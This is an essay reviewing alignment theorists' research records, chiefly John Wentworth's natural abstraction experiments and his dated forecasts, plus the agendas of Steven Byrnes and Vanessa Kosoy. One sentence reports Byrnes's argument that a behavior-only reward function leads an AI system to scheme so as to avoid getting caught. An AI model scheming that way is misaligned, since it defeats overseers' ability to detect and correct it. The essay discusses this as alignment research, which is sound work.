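When Wentworth announced his project in April 2021, he proposed an experiment for each of his three claims. He would simulate a realistic system in detail and see whether a short summary contained all the information relevant to distant parts of it. He would check whether these summaries matched concepts people recognize. He would train neural networks in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, and look for those abstractions inside the networks. He hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would list the natural abstractions in any environment.

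Wentworth committed at least six months to testing the hypothesis, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. His final test was whether the thermometer, applied to the real world, would return objects that people recognize. He did not say how many mismatches would count against the hypothesis, and a later reviewer of the post asked what would count as success or failure.

Wentworth reported that September, in a second post titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that he had run none of the three experiments in those six months. All of them needed a way to compute which information matters at a distance, and the obvious method is far too slow. Even the answer can be too large to write down. If a piece of a chair consists of 100 patches of wood that can each be in 10 states, a full table of probabilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

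Wentworth already had a method for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, he had shown that this method needs only standard matrix operations. He planned to treat more complicated systems as linear over small regions, then learn from experiments how to go beyond that approximation.

The plan "ran straight into a brick wall" because of chaos. A chaotic system wanders far from its starting point and later comes back very close to it. Someone who looks only at a small region sees paths moving apart but misses the long loop that brings them back, so they can't tell which information the system will destroy. One reader replied that Wentworth had given up on simple cases too quickly, since plenty of useful systems are not chaotic and the Telephone Theorem does not depend on chaos. The reader suggested linear systems with feedback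 loops as an intermediate step.

Wentworth went back to theory, and the Telephone Theorem was his favorite result of the six months. He had found the main idea early on but dismissed it as a dead end because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. Two and a half months later, he realized how it could be used. He also generalized the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, an older result in statistics, which shows that variables with a short enough common summary must have distributions from a fairly narrow family. Both results suggested more compact ways to store an abstraction.

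The project was mathematically productive but did not test the hypothesis. The linear approximation failed because it was unsuited to chaotic systems, and it would have failed whether or not minds converge on the same concepts. Wentworth felt "very close" to a program that could take in a simulation and return its natural abstractions.

### The Game of Life and a small image network

A year later, John Wentworth still did not have the program, but he had tried two smaller experiments, which he described in his 2022 update.

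One experiment used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that a simple rule switches on or off according to the state of their neighbors. It is a good place to look for natural abstractions because its rules are completely known and people who watch it soon notice moving shapes, the best known of which are gliders. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate its natural abstractions, but this "basically did not work". They had not written it up, so outsiders could not tell whether shapes like gliders fail to fit the mathematics or the calculation went wrong.

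The other experiment looked for "local" natural abstractions in a neural network that generates images, and Wentworth reported that it "worked quite well". He later added that the network was a small one for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He had not written up this experiment either, and his only explanation of "local" was "in a certain sense".

Wentworth said a computational experiment takes him a few days, or at most a couple of weeks, while developing theory takes far longer. He had learned what he needed from these two experiments and went back to the theory. That may have been the best use of his time, but even a short post with some of the generated images would have let others judge the only practical test he considered a success.

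### The image editor and fluid mechanics

By the end of 2023, Wentworth thought natural latents had removed the main theoretical obstacle, which was that his earlier mathematics handled approximation badly. He and Lorell moved on to the theory-practice gap, the work needed to turn a theory into a method that works on real systems. They wanted to build a product because users would show them how well the theory worked.

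Wentworth and Lorell chose an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. Other people had built similar tools, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped natural latents would match human concepts better, so that a user could change a recognizable thing in the picture and get a natural-looking result.

They called their approach a "speedrun", after the practice of finishing a video game as fast as possible. At every step they tried the easiest and crudest method. They thought it probably wouldn't work, but expected to learn something useful from the failure. After three to four months, the approach had not worked very well, and they had learned little. They now consider the project a major mistake.

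When a reader asked how this fitted with the earlier success, Wentworth answered that the two experiments had worked about equally well, but he had raised his standard. With the digits, he had been content to change anything in any natural way, whereas in the editor he wanted to do things like move one person's head. His answer makes the 2022 result much less impressive, because image generators often produce a plausible picture when someone adjusts their internal numbers, so a natural-looking change is weak evidence for this theory in particular. A better test would have been to show people edits made with natural latents alongside edits made with an existing method and ask which they preferred. Wentworth and Lorell did not report such a comparison.

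They also spent several weeks in 2024 applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, but the work produced nothing notable. Nobody can simulate every molecule of a large body of fluid, so programmers must choose by hand which summaries to use at each scale. A program that found the right summaries by itself could give more accurate results for the same computing power, and Wentworth thought an ideal version would make today's fluid simulators obsolete. Anyone could check such a claim by running both programs on the same problem, which makes this the best of his tests for an outsider.

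In his 2025 update, Wentworth listed problems that natural latents leave open, and one of them may explain why fluids were so hard. The theory may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, but it provides little information about the law that connects them. A fluid simulator also needs that law, so the failure is not surprising even if natural latents are the right account of which variables matter.

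### What the tests could have shown

Researchers can't learn much from the failure of a test they expected to fail. Suppose a rough image editor had a 10 percent chance of working if the theory is right and a 1 percent chance if it is wrong. Success would have multiplied the odds in the theory's favor by 10, but failure lowers them by only about 9 percent, and four independent failures of this kind would lower them by only about a third.

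The failures are stronger evidence about whether the theory is close to being useful. Even if the theory is true, Wentworth can't use it to set an AI system's goals in this way unless someone finds, in time, a method that works on large networks.

Also, in most of his experiments, a program's failure to find a natural latent could mean either that none existed or that the program had missed it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* addresses this with a method that limits how much worse its result can be than the best possible one. If the method does not find a very good natural latent, researchers can conclude that none exists, which would make a failed search in the Game of Life informative.

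A reader suggested a more direct experiment. Researchers could take a system such as a simple model of a magnet and train a neural network to produce variables that make different parts of its input independent, with a penalty for unnecessary information. They could then compare these variables with the ones scientists already use for that system. This would test whether the mathematics recovers human concepts, and no one would have to build a product. The scientists' variables would also give the researchers a standard they could not adjust afterwards.

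Wentworth's choice of image networks was controversial. He prefers them to language models because people have already sorted the world into concepts by the time they write about it. A researcher who finds "dog" in a language model may have learned only how the word relates to other words. Critics replied that text is cleaner than a grid of pixels, and that methods for interpreting networks often work better on large language models than on smaller networks of other kinds. Wentworth's reasoning is sound for his purpose, since finding human concepts in human writing would be too easy a success, but it led him to choose the harder material.

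Another reader worried that Wentworth would keep getting theoretical results in other settings while the real difficulty lay in making the theory work on neural networks. Wentworth replied that he worries more about the opposite mistake of learning things about today's networks that don't carry over to future ones. Both dangers are real, but researchers can test now whether the theory fails on today's networks.

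### Work in 2025 and 2026

Most work on natural latents since then has been mathematical. The 2025 paper contains the coin calculation but no experiment. Wentworth and Lorell offer its other examples, such as the gas, as intuitive illustrations. The gas is also weak support for the theory because Wentworth had it in mind from the start, so he would have rejected any definition that did not fit it.

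Their case that minds do converge rests on other people's findings. Researchers have found human-recognizable concepts inside neural networks and have successfully merged separate networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) presented evidence that different modern networks represent data in similar ways. These findings are encouraging for the general hypothesis but have other possible explanations. Merged networks are often fine-tuned versions of the same original, and large networks learn from much the same human-made data. None of the findings shows that the shared concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. Shallow Review lists eight outputs for the whole area, and most are theory too.

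At the end of 2024, Wentworth said that he and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator. In his 2025 update, he reported no result from it and wrote that their main focus had moved from natural latents to finding the next step. One approach he described was to train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world and see which representations they share. This would directly test his claim about convergence, but he said they understood this approach less well than the study of physical systems.

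Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a system has a natural latent in the looser sense of 2023, it also has one in the stricter sense, with an error not much larger. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for an answer, and that August, after spending most of four months on the problem, they announced their own proof. One step turned out to be invalid, and they said at the top of the announcement post that they could not repair it. About a year later they had a new proof.

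The result could make experiments easier. Researchers can look for looser natural latents in an ordinary dataset by searching for three variables, each of which accounts for the connection between the other two. If they find them, the theorem guarantees that a stricter natural latent exists for two of the three, and they could try to compute it and see whether it is a concept people already use. Wentworth and Lorell described this kind of search in 2025 but do not seem to have published the results of one.

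## Wentworth's dated forecasts and his yearly reports on them

John Wentworth has also made dated forecasts about his research. In *The Plan* (December 2021), he gave his approach to alignment a better than 50 percent chance of working before AGI arrived, and he has reported on the plan every December since. Most of his forecasts concern something a reader can look for, such as a working program or a change in what other researchers work on, whereas MIRI scored its research on a scale whose labels it never defined.

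### Why he expected to succeed

Wentworth planned to clear up basic confusions about agency, and then to build an AI system that learns what people value and acts on it. He thought researchers did not yet know which questions to ask, which approximations to trust or how to divide the problem into parts. For example, nobody could say in general whether a bacterium has goals, or what it means for one agent to try to help another. Satellite engineers already know which questions, approximations and subproblems matter in their work, so they can expect the methods that worked for the last satellite to work for the next.

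Wentworth's median estimate of the time left before AGI was 10 to 15 years. MIRI's theorists had made slow progress, so he had to explain why he expected to go so much faster. He argued that MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI system with certain guarantees, while he wanted to understand every kind of agent, including cats, organizations and markets. In the tiling problem, for example, he saw an agent that makes copies of itself as a simple model of evolution. Researchers could add small copying errors, work out the consequences and compare them with real organisms. MIRI had instead set up the problem in terms of formal systems that prove things about their successors, which nobody would choose as a model of evolution. Wentworth expected the more general theory to be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning supply so much data about existing agents.

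This is a good argument, but the general theory had difficulties of its own. By the time of *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth thought that about 80 percent of the tiling problem was defining exactly what makes one thing a copy of another, which is a question about abstraction. He put tiling on a list of problems for later.

In 2021 Wentworth planned to deal with abstraction and then move on to "selection theorems", which would explain why evolution and training tend to produce certain structures, such as separate modules. He expected these theorems to get him most of the way to his goal. Four years later he was still working on abstraction. For the selection theorems, he had come to rely on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that other researchers are applying to how neural networks learn.

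### The forecasts and their results

The table lists Wentworth's main forecasts. Where he gave a number of years, the due date is that many years after the month he made the estimate.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Later report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 50% chance that the plan works in time | Dec 2021 | Before AGI | Dec 2024: below 50% | Open, but he lowered it |
| Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions | Dec 2021 | Mid-2022 | Dec 2022: "basically didn't happen" | Missed |
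| Core theory in about 3 years | Dec 2021, published Dec 2022 | About Dec 2024 | Dec 2025: next "foothold" still to find | Missed |
| Whole plan in about 8 years | Dec 2021, published Dec 2022 | About Dec 2029 | Dec 2024: needs 3 to 4 times the productivity | Open, far behind |
| The field has a paradigm in about 5 years | Dec 2021 | About Dec 2026 | Dec 2024: hope "basically dead" | Missed |
| Wentworth himself has a workable paradigm in about 5 years | Dec 2021 | About Dec 2026 | Dec 2025: "very exploratory" | Not met at his last report |
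| 40% chance that the field converges on decoding neural networks | Dec 2022 | Dec 2023 to Dec 2024 | Dec 2024: most researchers chose easier problems | Did not happen |
| Excitement about reasoning models probably overblown | Dec 2024 | Late 2026 to late 2027 | None | Open, looks doubtful |
| If it is overblown, an AI winter is likely | Dec 2024 | About Dec 2025 | None | No winter came |

Nobody can settle the first forecast until somebody builds AGI, so for now readers can only follow how Wentworth revised it. In December 2022 he was slightly more optimistic than the year before. In December 2024 he wrote that he had no very firm number, but that it was "definitely below 50%". That could mean a minor correction, such as from 55 to 45 percent, or a loss of most of his confidence, such as from 55 to 10. A lower estimate also doesn't prove that the first one was wrong, since bad news is a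 reason to lower even a sensible forecast.

The second forecast is much easier to judge. In 2021 Wentworth said he expected or hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, while he worked on other things. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he reported that he did not have them.

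Wentworth blamed how he had spent his time. In the first half of 2022 he said yes to nearly every conference and workshop, and later considered this a mistake. He also trained new researchers and wrote introductory arguments about alignment strategy because he knew of no good ones to point people to. He resolved to turn down most conferences and hand over most of the training. These commitments may well have delayed the algorithms, but at the end of 2025 he still didn't have a program that extracts abstractions efficiently, so lack of time in 2022 was probably not the main obstacle.

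### Three years for the core theory

In his public estimate in 2021, Wentworth allowed for the usual delays and unpleasant surprises. A year later he said that his private estimate had been more optimistic. Based on how fast the work seemed to be going, he had expected the plan to take about eight years, with about three spent on the central concepts of agent foundations and five on crossing the theory-practice gap.

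Publishing this estimate let readers hold him to it. At the time he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead, with seven years to go. He wrote that theory had moved considerably faster than he expected, and that almost everything else in agent foundations became much easier with a decent working account of abstraction.

On this schedule, the core theory would have been ready around the end of 2024. A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) suggested that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous "foothold" anyone had on the core problem, and called them the first core mathematical piece of the future theory. His main focus was now finding the next foothold, and he did not know what it would look like.

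The end of 2024 is only a rough date, because Wentworth had expected the theoretical and practical work to overlap, with the theory mostly coming first. He and David Lorell spent several months of 2024 on practical projects. Even with another year added for this, the estimate was much too optimistic.

The 2022 report also shows how hard it is for a theorist to tell how much of a theory is done. The mathematics that Wentworth thought was ahead of schedule had three serious limitations: it needed infinite systems, dealt badly with approximation, and applied only to models that someone could draw as a network of causes. Natural latents removed all three in 2023. This was real progress, but he spent the year after the report rebuilding work he had already counted as progress. He still had no account of abstraction where nothing is uncertain, as in pure mathematics, and hoped that category theorists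 would supply one.

### A paradigm within five years

Wentworth's most important forecast in 2021 was that alignment research would go through a "phase transition" within about five years. Researchers would go from not knowing what questions to ask or what tools to use to having a general roadmap and a toolset. He expected progress to be slow until the transition and much faster afterwards. He called this forecast "load-bearing" because it was the reason he thought 10 to 15 years might be enough. He based the five-year figure on the pace of research at the time and a gut feeling about how close the main ideas were to being right.

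Wentworth forecast that alignment researchers in general would share a paradigm. He was less sure of this field-wide forecast, so he added that he expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not anyone else adopted it.

#### The field-wide version

In December 2022 the field-wide version of Wentworth's forecast seemed to be coming true early. He thought that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all ended up working on roughly the same problem, how to match the concepts inside an AI system with things that people recognize. Interpretability researchers seemed to him to be approaching it through experiments. He guessed with 40 percent confidence that within one to two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He expected researchers to talk less about complicated training schemes and more about reading an AI system's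 concepts and writing a goal in terms of them.

The evidence for this was thin, because three theorists with related interests are a small sample of a field. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he had in mind, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant had not published much on the subject yet. Wentworth also admitted that many interpretability researchers had not accepted a central part of his view. He thinks they need a mathematical understanding of the structures in the world that a network represents, and that labeling parts of the network with English phrases is almost useless. He expected them to accept this fairly quickly because their experiments gave them such good feedback.

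Two years later Wentworth wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that his hope for a field-wide paradigm was "basically dead". He saw "some degree of paradigm formation", but thought most researchers had converged on problems that were easy to work on. He compared them to the drunk man in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

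The convergence that Wentworth had given a 40 percent chance did not happen. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. His score is 0.4² = 0.16, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One forecast shows very little about anyone's calibration, and unfortunately he published few probabilities of this kind.

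Wentworth explained the failure using two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, realizes how hard it is and that she has made no progress, and switches to governance. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem, produces some modest results and gets more funding. His output is visible even though its effect on humanity's safety is hard to measure. After this happens enough times, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems. Wentworth also thought that many newcomers instinctively avoid problems with no obvious starting point, and that few have the technical background to find one. He thought this required roughly the background of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience.

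Wentworth took it as given that most of the field was working on the wrong problems and referred readers to earlier arguments, including Soares's post on how various plans miss the hard parts of alignment. One later reviewer objected that the field was growing every year, with many approaches to agent foundations among the new work, and that much of what Wentworth complained about was a sensible preference for tractable problems. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in a major training program. These objections matter a good deal to his criticism of other researchers but much less to the verdict on his forecast, because there he was conceding that the paradigm he had hoped for had not arrived.

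Someone could still argue that the field does have a paradigm, though not the one Wentworth wanted. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, describes prosaic alignment as more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety. The idea comes from a November 2016 essay by Christiano, who thought people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that researchers should therefore study how to align such systems. In 2021 Wentworth had allowed for more than one possible future paradigm, so a generous judge might count this as a success for him.

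That reading is hard to defend, because prosaic alignment was already five years old when Wentworth called the field preparadigmatic. He predicted that researchers would become able to investigate basic questions about agents by experiment, with methods that still work on new kinds of system. The field-wide version of this forecast failed, because most of the field did not adopt such methods or even, by his account, work towards them.

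#### The personal version

Wentworth described in 2021 what a workable paradigm might let him do. With an efficient version of his abstraction thermometer, he could measure, in standard units, whether a model has a concept of a tree or of human values. He did not think other people would find this plausible yet. He also described another route, through selection theorems, and said there were more, all leading to experiments that would test his theory.

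Wentworth has some of what a paradigm requires. He and Lorell have a precise result about when one agent can translate another's concepts into its own, and they have worked on much the same questions for years. They also have a regular set of test cases. In one, they ask how the mathematics would describe a solid object simulated as a set of connected particles, and then how it would describe the same object simulated as a pattern of lit-up cells in a grid. With a good theory, they should find the same object both times. If an idea survives these discussions, they write a small program to test it.

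Wentworth still lacks the thermometer and the steady feedback it was supposed to bring. At the end of 2024 he wrote that his source of empirical feedback was "not really up and running yet". A year later he described the search for the next foothold as wide open. People with a paradigm generally know what sort of result they are looking for, even if they can't say when they will find it. By his own description, Wentworth did not know what sort of result he was looking for, so the personal version of his forecast had not come true with a year to go.

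In early December 2026, it is slightly too soon to judge this forecast conclusively. Wentworth published his last three reports between December 29 and 31, so his 2026 report would not be due for several weeks, and "about five years" is approximate. The proof he and Lorell completed in 2026 strengthens their theory, but it isn't the measuring instrument he described. Unless he has built one in the meantime, he will have missed this forecast too.

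### From dates to bottlenecks

Wentworth gave dates or probabilities in 2021 and 2022 but set no new dated goals in his 2023 report. He explained there that he doesn't try to make any particular plan happen. He imagines many ways things could go well, looks for problems that come up in most of them, and works on those because they will probably come up in the real future too. He calls these problems "robust bottlenecks", and the main one is abstraction.

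As an example, he imagined someone in 1940 who wanted to build an amplifier from solid materials instead of vacuum tubes. This person could not know which material or design would work, but they could develop the ability to build prototypes quickly, measure the electric fields inside them and find the exact cause of any strange result. These abilities would help in most of the ways the invention might happen.

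In the 2024 report he instead measured progress by how much more productive he and Lorell needed to be. Earlier that year, they had estimated that they would need to become another three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. He thought this was plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

The estimate is more pessimistic than it sounds. In one of his timelines that year, Wentworth put AGI about ten years away. If he and Lorell needed to work three to four times as fast to finish by then, the remaining work would take 30 to 40 years at their current pace. Two years earlier, he had thought that seven years' work remained. The figures are not strictly comparable, because by 2024 he expected much less help from the rest of the field, but that drop in expected help is itself a large change to the plan. He did not say in 2025 whether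 he and Lorell had become more productive.

He softened the news by saying that their results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. That may be true, but readers can't check what he expected in 2020, and he was behind the forecast he put in writing in 2021.

The 2025 report contains a list of open questions with no dates. Besides the question of how to find high-level laws, it includes these:

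- Why do so many technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to charts of which task depends on which, consist of boxes joined by lines? If every natural abstraction fits this format, can someone prove it, and if not, what format does?
- Natural latents specify what information one part of a system carries about another, but what is the natural way to represent that information?
- Given a high-level summary, how can a program generate a realistic example of the low-level details in one small region? To do so it would first need realistic conditions at the region's edge, and nobody knows how to generate those either.

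He also wants to know how structure in the world ends up inside a neural network. Ideally, the answer would let researchers look inside a network and discover structure they had not known about.

There is a good case for giving up dates. Researchers can't predict when they will have a new idea, and one who promises results by June has a reason to choose a problem that will produce some by then. In Wentworth's story, Bob outlasts Alice by choosing such problems. The list is also more precise in some ways than Wentworth's earlier goals. Everybody would recognize a proof that all natural abstractions fit the format of boxes and lines, but people could argue for a long time about whether the field has a paradigm.

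Wentworth's plan has to work before somebody builds AGI, so the date matters as much as the result. To tell whether he is on track, he needs some estimate of how long the remaining work will take, and he evidently still makes such estimates, since he and Lorell made one in 2024. Uncertainty is a reason to publish a range or a probability, as he did with his 40 percent guess. He could say, for example, that he sees a 30 percent chance of answering the question about diagrams by the end of 2027. Without such forecasts, he could replace half the list every year and readers couldn't tell whether he had fallen behind.

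There is little sign that Wentworth stopped giving dates to avoid embarrassment, although he stopped after missing the first one. He reported the missed algorithms without being pressed, linked to his old forecasts in later reports, and said publicly that his hopes for the field had failed. The change mainly hurts readers, who can no longer measure his progress as they could in 2022.

### Theory running ahead of practice

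In his 2022 report, Wentworth wrote that theory was going considerably faster than he had expected and practice mildly slower. He called this combination a potential "red flag" because it is what one would see if a theory were losing touch with reality. Theorists can always find something new to prove, even about an idea that describes nothing real, but attempts to use such an idea will keep failing. Wentworth thought the difference was too small to worry about "yet".

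Two years later, a reader quoted this passage to Wentworth and asked how hard it had since been to cross the theory-practice gap. He replied that the difficulty had been "pretty on-par" with his expectations. By then he had also tried the image editor and the work on fluids, and neither had produced a useful method.

His answer makes sense if he was thinking of his private schedule, which allowed five years for practical work and ran until 2029. It also fits his expectation that the crude version of the image editor would fail. It makes less sense given his hope in 2021 of having algorithms ready for engineers within about six months. His expectations had fallen since then, which made it easier for results to match them.

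The danger he had described also remains when results match expectations. A theory that fails its first five practical tests has still failed five times, even if the theorist correctly expected it to. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that if a theory doesn't work in practice, "then we're still confused". By that stricter standard, he was still confused about abstraction at the end of 2025.

He argued for patience in the same post because the gap should be very hard to cross only the first few times. Once engineers had made one kind of transistor work, they could design many other devices without much new theory. If abstraction is similar, a run of successes could follow years of failure. This is possible, but a theory that never works would also produce years of failure, so the argument gives an outsider no reason to expect a success soon.

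A failed test can also help a theorist a lot if the failure is informative. Some years before 2023, Wentworth tried a simple version of a common idea, which is to find the part of a system that behaves like an agent and read off its goals. He took biologists' equations for how the bacterium *E. coli* moves towards food and looked for a very simple probabilistic model inside them. The calculation was extremely unstable, because far too many models fitted about equally well. He concluded that the usual definitions leave out something people rely on when they recognize an agent, perhaps that the variables in an agent's model of the world have to correspond to things in the world. He learned from this failure what to look for next, which he did not learn from the failure of the image editor.

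### AI timelines and the winter that did not come

Wentworth's estimate of when AGI would arrive moved little between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 his median was 10 to 15 years away, or 2031 to 2036. In 2022 he gave 9 to 14 years, the same range of dates. He explained in the discussion under the 2022 report that deep learning seemed to be about one breakthrough away from human-level AI, meaning a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. He put the chance of AGI within about five years at perhaps 20 to 30 percent, and said he would expect a much longer wait if another year or two passed without such a breakthrough.

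At the end of 2024, Wentworth gave two forecasts instead of one. OpenAI had recently introduced o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length before they answer. His forecast depended on whether models of this type, perhaps with a better underlying language model, would become able to improve themselves without human help across a wide range of abilities. His best guess was that they would not and that the excitement about them was "very overblown", though he wasn't very confident. In that case, AGI was still one breakthrough and about ten years away, and he thought an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse after AI has disappointed people, was likely "in the next year or so". If the excitement was justified, self-improving AI was more like two to three years away.

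So the date Wentworth thought most likely, around 2034, was still within his original range. His estimate of the time left had changed much less than his estimate of how fast the work would go. He said he had become pessimistic mainly because he no longer expected other researchers to help enough, whereas the pessimism of MIRI's leaders in 2024 owed a lot to the speed of AI.

The AI winter did not arrive, though for part of 2025 Wentworth might have felt that events were supporting his forecast. According to Wiblin (2026), expectations of early AGI spread quickly after the first reasoning models, but in the second half of 2025 people's forecasts moved even later than they had been before. This was only a change in forecasters' expectations, however, and it did not last. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher explained why they now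 expected AI to advance much sooner. They had nearly doubled their estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to a little under 30. They also expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a person years, as long as the results were easy and inexpensive to check.

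Wentworth thought a winter was likely if the excitement was overblown, so the absence of one is evidence against that larger claim. Suppose he was 60 percent sure that the excitement was overblown, and put the chance of a winter by now at 70 percent if he was right and 5 percent if he was wrong. The absence of a winter should then lower his confidence to about 32 percent. He published no such numbers, so these are only an illustration, but anyone who held his view in 2024 should hold it less firmly now.

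Wentworth's forecast has not been refuted. The period he gave for self-improving AI, two to three years from December 2024, runs from December 2026 to December 2027 and is only now beginning. The researcher at Redwood also thought full automation by the end of 2028 was less likely than not. The world in 2026 is somewhere between the two futures Wentworth described, since AI is progressing very rapidly but people are still involved in directing it.

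Wentworth's record on AI winters is poor. He recalled telling a professor in 2014 or 2015 that deep learning looked like earlier waves of excitement and would end the same way. In 2021 he said another winter would not shock him, but conceded that the way of thinking behind that prediction had done badly over the past few years. In 2024 he again relied on a similar prediction, though it was at least specific enough that it could be proved wrong, and he had stated clearly what it depended on.

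Timelines affect Wentworth's plan less than most people's. In 2021 and again in 2023, he wrote that he would change strategy only when AGI was about 18 to 24 months away. Until then he would keep trying to understand agents, and then he would put together the best alignment method he could from what he had learned. He thought this last stage would take less than a year and had added a margin for delays. In his view, even partial understanding would be worth more than anything else he could do with the time. If AI systems end up doing much of the alignment research, people will still need to understand the subject well enough to recognize good work.

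This rule is a commitment that readers can check against his timelines. If AGI was two to three years away in December 2024, the time to change strategy came between that month and June 2026. If AGI was ten years away, that time won't come before 2032. In his December 2025 report, he planned to keep working on foundations "until very late in the game", but he did not say how late he thought it was. A reader commenting on the report asked how his timelines had changed and suggested that five years might be about right.

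## Yearly reviews and status reports by other theorists

Wentworth's dated forecasts look unusual next to the reports of three other theorists, none of which includes a probability of success by a given date. Steven Byrnes writes down his plans for the coming year and later reports what he did. Vanessa Kosoy keeps a public list of open problems and adds notes when somebody makes progress on one. Wei Dai has listed the open questions in a theory of his own.

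### What Byrnes is trying to find out

Byrnes expects somebody to build AGI that learns roughly as the human brain does, by trial and error guided by rewards. The developers will have to write a reward function, the part of the program that determines what the system is rewarded for and how much. He wants them to find a good one in the literature before an obvious but bad choice becomes dangerous. Humans are his main example of how this might work. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives that make pain bad and food good when we are hungry. Some of these drives lead to compassion, friendship and a sense of fairness, and others to spite. If he could describe the ones that lead to compassion, friendship and fairness precisely enough to program, developers might be able to give an AI system something similar.

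Genes set up the drives before birth, but the cortex learns its concepts from experience and stores them without labels. Someone who hears from Jun that Xiu thinks they are cute will probably feel pleased. The genome contains nothing about Xiu, so it can't specify which pattern of brain activity will represent this news. Yet some innate circuit responds to it, and would respond differently if the admirer were Fang. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, which had puzzled him since he took up neuroscience in 2019.

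### His plans and what came of them

Byrnes published reviews at the end of 2022, 2024 and 2025, each with a plan for what came next. He skipped 2023, so the 2022 plan ran for two years.

| Plan | Made | What he later reported |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how human social instincts operate in the brain | End of 2022 | 2024: a first sketch covering compassion, spite and the drive to feel liked |
| Think about the big picture of safe AGI, including what its reward function should be | End of 2024 | 2025: spent the year on it, but has no reward function he trusts |
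| Then probably go back to neuroscience | End of 2024 | 2025: mostly still on hold, apart from three follow-up posts on social drives and some odds and ends |
| Probably turn some posts into a neuroscience journal paper by spring | End of 2024 | 2025: no mention of it |
| Solve alignment for brain-like AGI, or prove that no solution exists, or make progress towards either | End of 2025 | Not yet due |

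In 2022 Byrnes said he still didn't know how social instincts worked. He had spent the second half of that year reading about the hypothalamus and related areas, and he wanted to spend more time proposing mechanisms and matching them to what he had read. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he called 2024 a "banner year". The breakthrough had begun in late 2023, when he guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired, which gave him one specific instinct to explain. He then realized he was confused about social status, spent the first months of 2024 sorting that out, and replaced a flawed part of an earlier series of posts. Many later leads were dead ends. By December he had a sketch in which compassion and spite come from related mechanisms, which surprised him.

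The sketch is a hypothesis, and he called many of its details hazy. In 2022 he suspected that nobody could do the experiments needed to choose between rival theories, because human instincts may differ from those of rats in important ways. By 2024 he hoped brain mapping would supply some of the missing measurements within a few years.

### Why 2025 felt like wading through mud

In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes wrote that his research had felt like "zipping down a street" in 2024 and like wading waist-deep through mud in 2025. He had moved from asking how the brain produces kindness to asking how to build a kind machine, and he gave several reasons why the second question is harder. Neuroscientists have already collected a lot of evidence about the brain, but nobody can run experiments on brain-like AGI because it doesn't exist. A question about how the brain does something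 must also have an answer, because the brain does it, whereas alignment may have no solution. And he already understood most of the neuroscience, so his work there was clearing up small patches of confusion.

Since at least 2022, he has considered two kinds of plan. One is to plant good desires directly in the system, such as wanting to follow the law. He worries that these desires won't survive as the system keeps learning and starts to think in new concepts. The other is to give it a reward function modeled on human social instincts. His main worry is that these instincts may produce decent behavior only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power, and an AGI would probably do neither. He now sees the plans as two points on a spectrum, but he dislikes the whole spectrum, so this hasn't helped him much.

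A slow year after a fast one may therefore reflect the problem he chose more than how well he worked. He had deliberately switched from neuroscience to alignment because he thought he could do the most good there, even though staying in neuroscience would have made it easier to report good progress every year.

In his own review of the year, Byrnes said he was proudest of his "deconfusion" about reward functions. He wrote that his list of things he had learned since 2024 got "pretty long", but he did not include it. Outsiders can still check much of his work because he published his ideas throughout the year. One of his posts argues that a reward function based only on outward behavior leads to scheming, since the system learns to avoid getting caught. His colleague Seth Herd found a critical mistake in a draft on social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote it. MIRI's secrecy had made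 this kind of correction much harder.

He is also open about what he dropped, except that he didn't explain what had happened to the journal paper. He had meant to write about a world with several competing AGIs, but ended up with notes and "much lingering confusion" and gave up for the time being.

His plan for 2026 is almost impossible to fail, because any progress towards a solution, or towards a proof that there is none, would count. His immediate next steps are easier to check. For example, readers will be able to see whether he has worked out what would happen if somebody built an AGI with something like human social instincts. He published his last review on December 11, so the next may appear soon.

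The value of Byrnes's project depends partly on his guess that systems like today's language models will stop improving before they reach AGI, and that brain-like systems will get there later. He conceded in both 2024 and 2025 that this had not happened yet, adding each time, "But any day now, right?" The guess has no date, so nobody can score it, but each further year of fast progress makes it look a little worse.

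In January 2026, Kosoy commented on his 2024 review. She doubted that he would find human goals in the brain in a form anyone could copy into an AI system. But she thought his work could help broaden a mathematical theory of agents to include people, and hoped it would connect more directly to that mathematics.

### Kosoy's list of problems

Kosoy first set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. Five years later, Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, mostly stood by the original philosophy but updated the problems and results. She takes AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, as her starting point and lists five main problems with it:

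- **Computing power.** Nobody can run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computation.
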